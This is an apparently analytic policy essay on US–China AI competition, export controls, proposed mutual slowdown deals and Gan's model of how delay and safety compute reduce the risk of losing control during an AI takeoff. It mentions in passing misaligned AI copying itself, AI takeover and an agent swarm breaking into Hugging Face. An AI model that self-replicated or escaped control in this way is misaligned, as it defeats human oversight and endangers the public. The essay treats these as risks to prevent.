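Developers racing to build AGI could lose control of it, a danger that earlier arms races didn't have. Rendall and colleagues argue that it is quicker and easier to build AGI without making it safe, so the developers most willing to skip safety may get there first. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The case for speed depends on the danger being negligible, and although such surveys are guesses, they make that hard to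 assume.

The paper also disputes Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives a country room to get alignment right. It questions whether the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and warns that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home. It also questions whether the country would use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. This last objection is the hardest to answer, because a lead doesn't improve safety unless the leader slows down. Amodei's proposals for embedded evaluators and legal speed limits are meant to ensure that the leader does so.

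### A short lead at a lasting cost

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for dropping safety rules to develop AI faster. The policy makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, safety rules slow developers substantially, and being first improves a country's security more than rushing harms it. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

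His evidence on the lead comes from a public leaderboard where users compare different models' answers. The best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024, and 1.7 per cent ahead in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though America had far more computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

The harms, by contrast, may be permanent. A legislature that restores a repealed safety rule cannot recall model weights that have already spread or a misaligned system that has copied itself. If a country gains six months by skipping tests and releases a dangerous model in that time, the danger will remain after the lead is gone.

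Abiri's figures may overstate how much of the lead has gone, since leaderboard scores don't translate directly into months. Chhabra's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead is a better guide, and a lead that short still supports Abiri's conclusion.

Abiri points out that China regulates AI too. A compulsory security assessment there delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months. His examples of rules that help innovation come mostly from other industries, such as cars and finance, and he admits that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs. Alexander's estimate that the main American AI bills would delay developers by a few days supports the case for regulation more directly.

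None of this counts against Amodei, who wants to keep both the safety rules and the lead. He supports chip controls partly because the lead is short, so critics of those controls need a different argument.

### How export controls could start a race

The analyst Paul Triolo describes a feedback loop in The Cairo Review, in which American officials cut off China's chips because they assume it wants AGI in order to dominate. Chinese officials conclude that the United States expects whoever gets AGI first to dominate, and that it intends to get it first. This gives them a reason to race that they may not have had before, and their response seems to confirm the American assumption.

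Triolo says that supporters of compute controls first wanted to prevent misuse by anyone and only later focused on China. He describes the leading Chinese developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the military, so controls justified by military risk would look like an attack on China's economy. He also argues that the controls hinder safety work, because American blacklists make it harder for Chinese organisations to attend AI conferences and no global safety rules can work without China. Finally, he warns that if China believed American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise wouldn't.

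Chinese commentators made a similar argument after Amodei's September essay. In the state-run *Global Times*, Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that containing China was pushing safety aside in American policy and warned against using AI governance to lock in an existing lead. A second *Global Times* article two days later, Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, went further, reporting experts' view that Amodei and Johnson both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies call for a slowdown when staying ahead gets harder, and that none would actually slow down. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans assume that other countries will treat them as they would treat others.

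The Chinese government wants the controls lifted whether or not they affect safety, so a state-run newspaper is poor evidence of what Americans intend. Ma's prediction also looks doubtful because Anthropic delayed its own training in November. But the articles, like the commerce ministry's response to the essay, show that Amodei's plan comes across in China as containment.

However, the controls can't have created China's ambitions. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in October 2018, four years before the first chip rules, to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. At most, the controls made an existing ambition more urgent. Loosening them also doesn't quickly undo the signal they sent, since China responded to the H200 decision by restricting imports of the chip.

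### Compute controls and authoritarian rule

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj, who helped lead the advice to the US government on chip export controls, gives a separate warning about the much harsher controls that some people propose to slow AI down everywhere. The post argues that whoever ran a system for controlling the world's compute would gain enormous power and might use it to make authoritarian rule permanent. Such a future could include enough suffering to be worse than extinction. The danger is greater when democracies are already weakening.

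Strict controls on AI chips would intrude on ordinary users more than controls on uranium do, although supporters often compare the two. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station without watching anyone who uses the electricity, but the same chip can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. One blogger spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else, and concluded that there probably isn't one. A strict system would therefore have to watch what ordinary people and businesses do with their computers.

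The blogger still considers some export controls justifiable, along with rules that make sellers check who their customers are. The warning is therefore a weak argument against the present American rules, which regulate sales and large data centres. It applies to a worldwide system of supervision, though the blogger gives no estimate to support the belief that such a system would probably be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. Still, people who want to slow AI down need to say who would control the chips and who could remove that person from office.

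### Is China already racing?

The argument that American policy could start a race depends on China not racing already. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three signs of this in 2025: governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the blunter claim that the race with China is largely a fiction and the real race is among mostly American companies.

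More recent reporting partly supports this view. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how shortages and government priorities have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, finds that Chinese officials are focused on spreading AI through the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

China's behaviour in 2026 also suggests that it is not sprinting for AGI. The government restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips and let Moonshot give away the weights of Kimi K3. Both decisions make more sense for a country that wants its own chip industry and wide use of its models.

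Chinese companies are trying to catch up on AI that improves itself, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It also describes a November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten human survival but didn't call for a slowdown. Some Chinese scholars want more urgency, including one who says China must not lose, as reported in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026).

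The premise therefore holds better for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. That is enough to support the argument that American policy could provoke a state-backed race, with far more money and secrecy than the companies have now. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because that risk depends on what developers build, whatever their government intends.

It also means that China might not reciprocate American restraint. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies could overtake them just by carrying on as they are, without any hostile intent, and the United States would end up with the worst outcome in the matrix.

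Some forms of restraint put a country at little disadvantage even if its rivals don't reciprocate. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment research, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Slowing down is a bigger disadvantage because it uses up the country's lead, so proposals for a deal with China would make each side's restraint conditional on the other's.

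## The case for trading controls for a mutual slowdown

Some people who want the United States and China to slow down value export controls mainly as something to bargain with. A chip ban that delays China gives American companies a few more months. If the United States could exchange the ban for limits on AI development in both countries, those companies might get years, because safety work would no longer use up their lead over China. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose such an exchange in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026).

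### Why China would refuse second place

Goldstein and Salib start from the claim that China won't agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. A simple freeze would do that. If the American lead is eight months, which is within Chhabra's estimate, and both countries stopped training more capable models on the same day, China would remain eight months of work behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If both countries halved their speed instead, China would need 16 months to do the same work. Without a deal, it can continue at full speed and hope to catch up.

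*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a formal model in which a mutual pause benefits both countries, because each spends less on development and faces a lower risk of catastrophe while its safety research continues. But the pause also preserves each country's share of strategic control, so the follower stays behind. A government that mainly fears catastrophe would accept that, while one that mainly fears domination might not. A time limit could help by making second place temporary. In the paper's example, the two countries pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Another option is a common ceiling, where the leader stops first and waits for the follower to reach the same level.

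Li Yuhua's (2026) article on the Chinese site Huxiu supports Goldstein and Salib's premise. Li compares the American slowdown proposals to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history where the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. Li argues that if China joins a common slowdown, American industry standards for testing models and monitoring compute could become the international rules and limit China's room to catch up. If China declines, Li expects others to accuse it of shirking responsibility for global safety.

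The Cold War precedent that Americans like to cite may not help either. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion piece from May 2026, describes its author telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had needed more than a decade to build toward nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

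### How the threat is meant to work

Throttling means slowing a rival's AI development by restricting what it can buy, such as chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power. The United States already does much of this. Goldstein and Salib want it to be ready to use the threat of throttling to negotiate a mutual slowdown, which would turn the restrictions into a bargaining tool.

In such a bargain, Washington would offer a limit that applied to both American and Chinese companies. If China refused, Washington would tighten export controls until China fell further behind. Chinese leaders would then have to compare the deal with a growing gap, rather than with their hope of catching up. If they accepted, the United States would not tighten the controls as long as China kept to the limit.

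In the version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's decision matrix that reflects the views of racing's supporters, a country scores 4 if it races while its rival holds back, and 3 if both hold back. On these numbers, taken literally, China would do worse by cheating on the deal than by keeping it if the threatened throttling lowered its score by more than one point. But American leaders face the same temptation to cheat, and American export controls do nothing to restrain them. China would need a penalty of its own, or good reason to believe that Washington fears a catastrophe enough to keep its word. One possible penalty is restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply and has restricted exports before.

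The threat also has to be adjustable. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes adjusting trade by pegging the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own. The peg is meant to keep the American advantage in compute at a fixed, favourable size, which is close to the permanent second place that China would reject. A negotiator could instead use this mechanism to allow better chips as China accepted limits and worse ones if it broke them.

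To make this trade, a president would need the power to lift restrictions as well as impose them. The three bills attached to the annual defence bill would make the threat of restrictions more believable by showing that Congress supports it, but they would also make the threat harder to withdraw. China has little reason to make concessions in return for relief that the president can't deliver.

### How much chips can buy

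*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that American policy puts too much weight on hardware. Chip smuggling is reportedly widespread, and Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serve as grey markets. Better algorithms and model designs also let developers improve their models without more computing power. The article's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. Countries also compete to spread AI through their economies, and smaller models that don't need the best chips are often good enough for that.

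Most of this is evidence that controls can't stop China, but the threat of controls can still be useful if refusing a deal would set China back. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. Its claim that the chokepoint is fading is a more serious problem for the bargain. If Chinese engineers need American chips less each year, Chinese leaders can wait for the threat to weaken. Supporters of a bargain could reply that this is a reason to make the offer soon.

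Chatham House would add other layers of control, including compute thresholds, limits on who can run powerful models and at what scale, and checks on customers who use frontier systems through the cloud. It says these work only if allies apply them together, and that changes in US policy have made allies wary. Those changes also weaken a bargain with China, which has no reason to accept limits in return for chips if it expects to get them anyway under the next president or in the next trade negotiation.

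Events in 2025 suggest that China wants some of the restricted goods. RANE (2025), a risk intelligence company, wrote in August that Chinese negotiators were reportedly pressing the United States to ease controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. But the United States then gave up some of its leverage over finished chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Trump obtained a trade truce in October without offering chips, then approved the H200 sales six weeks later and apparently received nothing from China in return. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the change to American fear of trade disruption and says that China didn't want the chips.

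That last claim is too strong. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers. In AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, a security expert named McGuire warns that the sales would triple the computing power China added in the following year. But the Chinese government guided companies not to complete their purchases of the chip, which competes with Huawei's.

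Memory might therefore be a better offer than finished chips. But it would also help Chinese companies build their own AI chips, which would weaken any later threat to withhold American ones, so the United States could probably make that trade only once.

### Offering a deal before imposing controls

Another objection is that the United States imposed controls before seeking a deal. It introduced the first chip controls in 2022 without offering to lift them in return for a limit on both sides, and it has not made such an offer since. Because China couldn't avoid the controls by agreeing to slow down, it had good reason to conclude that they were meant to hold it back. A deal requires some trust as well as leverage, and imposing controls first leaves too little trust.

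Offering the deal before imposing controls would make them unnecessary if China accepted. If it refused, Washington could still impose them, with a better explanation for its allies. Equal limits would also be easier for Washington to accept then, because the American lead would be smaller and the country would be giving up less. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic nuclear weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

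However, a country that is behind has little reason to accept a limit if refusing has no consequences, and it could stockpile chips during long talks. A short deadline would reduce the stockpiling. Washington also can no longer make the offer before imposing controls, which are now four years old. The closest remaining option is to say which controls it would suspend, and what limits it wants in exchange, before tightening anything further.

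### Threatening sabotage instead

Threats other than trade restrictions are also possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed.

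A country that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence has two reasons to interfere. The rival might succeed and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of what it has built. The threatened country could start by covertly interfering with the rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. If every government expects this response, none can expect to win by racing. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, a racing country tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up, whereas under mutual deterrence both slow down.

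The threat of sabotage would give China a way to punish American cheating, which the trade bargain otherwise lacks. Only the country that controls the chip supply can restrict the other's chips, but a follower can sabotage a leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives a related, selfish reason for Washington to hold back voluntarily. A preventive war with a rival of similar strength would probably be extremely damaging to the United States, so it benefits from not making other countries feel threatened enough to start one.

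The main objection to this kind of deterrence is that it needs a target the other side can find and damage. Frontier training now happens in huge data centres, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without such facilities. They also question how vulnerable a well-funded, state-backed project would be to cyberattack. If hacking didn't work, the remaining option would be a military strike on a nuclear power, which a government might not believe its rival would launch and which would be disastrous if it did. MAIM could therefore discourage a sprint for some years, but it isn't a substitute for an agreement on what each side may build.

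### What the two governments have done

Official agreement on AI began narrowly in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not an AI system, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. AI was on the agenda again when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. According to Townhall, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as risks for the leaders to address. Before the meeting, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* warned that China had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but was largely unwilling to make and keep robust commitments.

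Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's planned September meeting in Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss pacing directly, and suggested sharing AI research and finding a way to define urgent safety concerns. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement.

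The result was modest. The United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face attacked a Chinese bank, an American official could use the channel to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident before anyone retaliated. But neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either country may develop.

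The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that the administration issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, two days before Trump travelled. The timing looks like throttling, but the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't describe the rule as a penalty that China could avoid by agreeing to slow down.

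After the talks, Trump said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even a written agreement would cover only how armies use AI, so both countries could comply fully and still race to develop it.

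### What each side would have to give up

A real limit would cost far more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that Washington and Beijing lead other countries in capping the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research, while people could go on using today's safe applications. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on their plan and describes what governments would have to do:

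- They would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres.
- They would track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites.
- They would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, or that makes it easier to train models across scattered machines.

The United States would have to stop extending its lead and, to satisfy Goldstein and Salib's condition, would probably have to let China catch up. American companies would have to accept outside monitoring of their most valuable sites, and their investors would lose much of what they have paid for. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those agreements run for years and make sense only if AI keeps advancing quickly.

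China would have to give up the chance to overtake the United States. It would also have to let others track the output of its new chip factories, which it is building so that no foreign government can control its supply. Inspections would be intrusive for both countries, but there is a precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites.

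Neither country has offered any of this, partly because each would lose by going first. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that Washington fears a slowdown would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would fall further behind. In the *Agreements Have a Clock* model, too, racing is still the best response for a country that expects its rival to race. Neither side can yet be sure of catching the other if it cheats.

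Washington also hasn't decided whether it would trade away its controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between using them in deals with China and enforcing them robustly, and considers a middle path more likely. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026), former ambassador Michael McFaul recommends a middle course between complete containment and complete cooperation. A middle path may be sensible trade policy, but it is a poor basis for this bargain if the restrictions are strict enough to convince China of American hostility, too loose to frighten it, and never offered in exchange for a limit on AI development.

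Zhang and Du make a smaller proposal, that the two governments could work together to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries and shared software. They think this would require neither trust nor slower AI development. September's incident channel is a step in that direction. It was easier to agree on because it left both countries free to develop AI as fast as before.

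## Whether extra time makes AI safer

A lead over China, or a deal with it, lowers the risk only if developers use the extra months for safety work and that work makes their AI less dangerous. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of how much extra time can reduce the danger. Gan assumes that companies follow whatever rule a regulator sets, so evidence on whether they would use the time for safety has to come from their conduct in 2026.

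### The takeoff model

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) follows a single company through the takeoff, the period when AI systems do much of the research that improves them. The takeoff begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which lasts 18 months for a company going at full speed.

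The company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months. Better models also speed up capability research, so by the end it goes ten times as fast as it did at the start with the same number of chips. Progress is therefore slow for a year and then very fast. A company going at full speed covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

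Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, about how to align models, see what happens inside them and test them. Lessons from early models also reduce the danger from later ones. If the company uses its usual 5 per cent of compute for safety, each month of research reduces all later danger by 8.3 per cent. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, moving every chip into safety research would multiply its compute by 20 but its rate of learning by only 2.7.

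The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan expresses it as a hazard, the chance per month that this happens if it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

- h(F) is state hazard, the danger of having a model of capability F in use. It accrues every month, even if the company has stopped improving its models.
- k(F) × speed is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Here k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained per month. A company that takes twice as long over the same gain faces half the step hazard each month for twice as many months, so slowing down doesn't by itself change the total.
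- e^(−S) is the protection from safety knowledge. With no knowledge it equals 1, and each addition of 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff. At full speed H is 1.386, so the probability is 75 per cent. State and step hazard each contribute half of H. The monthly hazard starts at 0.0047 and ends at 1.2, a level that would give a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month.

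### The judgements behind the numbers

Gan took the main inputs, including the 18 months and the 75 per cent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. These inputs are judgements, not measurements. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group put together its proposals for slowing American AI in most of a week. The 75 per cent is high compared with other estimates that Gan cites. One group of forecasters gave 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers were 5 to 10 per cent.

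The AI Futures Project also judged that the risk would fall to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan models that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause brings the risk to 40 per cent. Because the model assumes that extra time reduces the risk, its results aren't evidence that it does. They show what would follow if the judgement is right, such as when to use the time and how much compute to move.

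### What a slowdown gains

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates that if the company halved its capability research, from 50 to 25 per cent of its compute, the takeoff would lengthen from 18 months to only 22.1, rather than doubling to 36.

One reason is that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so half the chips give 71 per cent of the speed. That alone would move the end to month 25.5. The other reason is that compute keeps growing, so the slowed company reaches each later level with more chips than a full-speed company had at that level.

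Research capacity doubles every 12 months, so on Gan's scale a full-speed company has used 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of it by month 18. The slowed company makes 0.71 times as much progress with each unit, so it needs 1.83 ÷ 0.71 = 2.59 units to reach the same point. Solving 2^(t/12) − 1 = 2.59 for t shows that it gets there in month 22.1.

In this example, the safety gained from the 4.1-month delay depends on where the freed chips go. If they all serve customers, the safety team keeps its 5 per cent of compute but has longer to work. By Gan's formulas, the final model is then about 30 per cent less dangerous per month of use than it would have been without the delay. If the chips go to safety research, raising its share of compute to 30 per cent, the final model is about 82 per cent less dangerous. If the company moved the same chips from customers to safety research without any delay, the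 reduction would still be about two thirds, more than twice the reduction from delay alone.

### When delay helps and when it hurts

A month's pause is worthwhile if the knowledge gained during it removes more hazard later than the current model creates in that month. At the start of the takeoff, the current model is weak and nearly all the danger lies ahead. A month's pause at that point, with the usual 5 per cent of compute spent on safety, adds about 0.002 of hazard during the month and removes 0.119 later.

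Late in the takeoff, the current model is already dangerous, and little hazard remains that new knowledge could reduce. A pause that starts in month 15.9 or later does more harm than good. If the company switches its capability researchers' chips to safety during the pause, that threshold moves to month 16.7. With the chips switched, a year-long pause at the very start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and in Gan's basic scenario no later start does better.

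If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down usually just means that dangerous models are in use for longer. In Gan's simulation, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute makes the takeoff a year longer and, if safety research is useless, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, a rule that makes the company do its research with models from 21 months earlier raises the probability by 16.8 points, because most of that delay comes near the end of the takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous.

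Even if safety research is useless, a year's pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points, because chips pile up during the pause and the company then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This assumes that a hurried step is no more dangerous than a slow one. If rushing makes training riskier, the stockpiled chips could mean that the pause raises the probability instead.

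There is also a case for slowing down later. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises part of an AI Futures Project plan, argues that stronger AI systems speed up safety work more and let researchers study the systems they are actually worried about. The plan depends on the risk staying fairly low until the slowdown.

Gan tests a version of this in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, and half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones. The best time for a year's pause then moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, to 27 per cent from 30 per cent for a pause at the start.

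This test may understate the case for waiting. In Gan's scenario, growing compute and better models speed up capability research 28-fold by the end of the takeoff. Safety research on a constant share of compute gets a growing number of chips, but it doesn't speed up at all in the basic version and speeds up only threefold in the test. If AI helped with both kinds of research equally, a later slowdown would look much better. But AI might help safety research less, because it may be comparatively bad at some alignment questions that are conceptual and have answers nobody can easily check.

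How long a slowdown needs to be also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. A regulator might promise to keep the hazard below about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead, but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

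To keep the hazard promise, the company would need enough safety knowledge to make its final model at least 57 times less dangerous than it would be with none. At the productivity Gan assumes, gaining that knowledge takes at least 17.2 months, even with every chip devoted to safety research. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff and 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take longer than that, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

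Gan describes a policy that does keep them when productivity is 69 per cent of the assumed level. The company spends a year on only safety research, then follows the full-speed schedule a year late, using its larger stock of chips to continue the safety work at the same time. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. But customers get no service for 30 months, which few companies could survive.

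These results describe one company following a rule. Gan adds competing companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the latter, a pause removes less risk if the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months.

### Who should give up the compute

In Gan's paper on compute, 50 per cent of chips initially go to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to serving customers. Chips for extra safety research can come from customers or from capability research. The regulator in the model limits customers' losses to 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

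If customers give up the chips and the shares stay constant, safety research can grow from 5 to 14.8 per cent of compute under that limit. Gan finds that it works better to spend more of the extra compute early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the risk that follows. Spending it this way cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the probability at full speed is 25 per cent.

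Capability research keeps all its chips under this rule, so each new level of AI arrives on its original date. A government that feared losing its lead could therefore require the change without giving up any of that lead. At this limit, letting the regulator also cut capability research improved the result by less than one percentage point.

For larger changes, whether the company should take chips only from customers or also from capability research depends on how much compute customers would get after the takeoff. A chip taken from capability research removes 25 per cent more hazard than one taken from customers, because it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level. But it delays the day when the company no longer needs those chips for capability research. The more of them that could go straight to serving customers on that day, the more customers lose from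 the delay. If customers would get more than 63.5 per cent of compute after the takeoff, the company should take chips only from them now. Below that share, it should take chips from capability research too.

Companies may spend a smaller share of their compute budget on customers than Gan initially assumes. Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at most 27 to 38 per cent of its compute spending went to paying customers. Gan concludes that, at 27 per cent, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip that research frees.

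### Whether companies use the time

Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its research compute to safety in one week of 2026, according to figures that Gan cites. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. One week at one company is a small sample, and the share of compute doesn't measure all of a safety team's work. But if the figure is typical, most of the research done in any extra time would be on capabilities unless something changed the split.

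Anthropic deliberately delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. It also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that this period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

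*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime. By Gan's numbers, two or three days at the start of the takeoff would lower a 75 per cent risk by about a quarter of a percentage point.

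That estimate covers only the postponement. The six weeks could do more good than a delay of two or three days suggests if the company spent them fixing alignment and security problems, which Amodei said was the purpose of the delay. Similarly, in Gan's example, moving chips into safety research mattered more than finishing late.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic maintained it throughout the takeoff. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

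In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's latest model themselves and got similar results. In their runs, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Researchers can keep working with the previous AI model while they wait, which is only slightly worse. Neither delay comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

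Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85, when the driver ought to stop. The comparison assumes that the driver can't learn anything about the road while moving slowly. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, though 14 days is a short time in which to do so.

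A larger cut in capability research could gain a year. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check it, and then shift chips from capability research to customers and safety. They estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by a year. In their illustration of a company today, that share is 64 per cent. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

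### Faster progress

Anthropic's progress was accelerating even as the company prepared to slow down. The evaluator METR studied the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

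*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

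Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

If AI progress doubles in pace, a six-week lead covers as much improvement as a three-month lead did before. In Gan's model, if safety research doesn't speed up as well, a takeoff of 9 months instead of 18 would leave the company with half the safety knowledge at the end and make each of the last steps in capability about 2.2 times as dangerous.

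Safety research may be speeding up too, but METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it provides little information about the alignment problems where researchers can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

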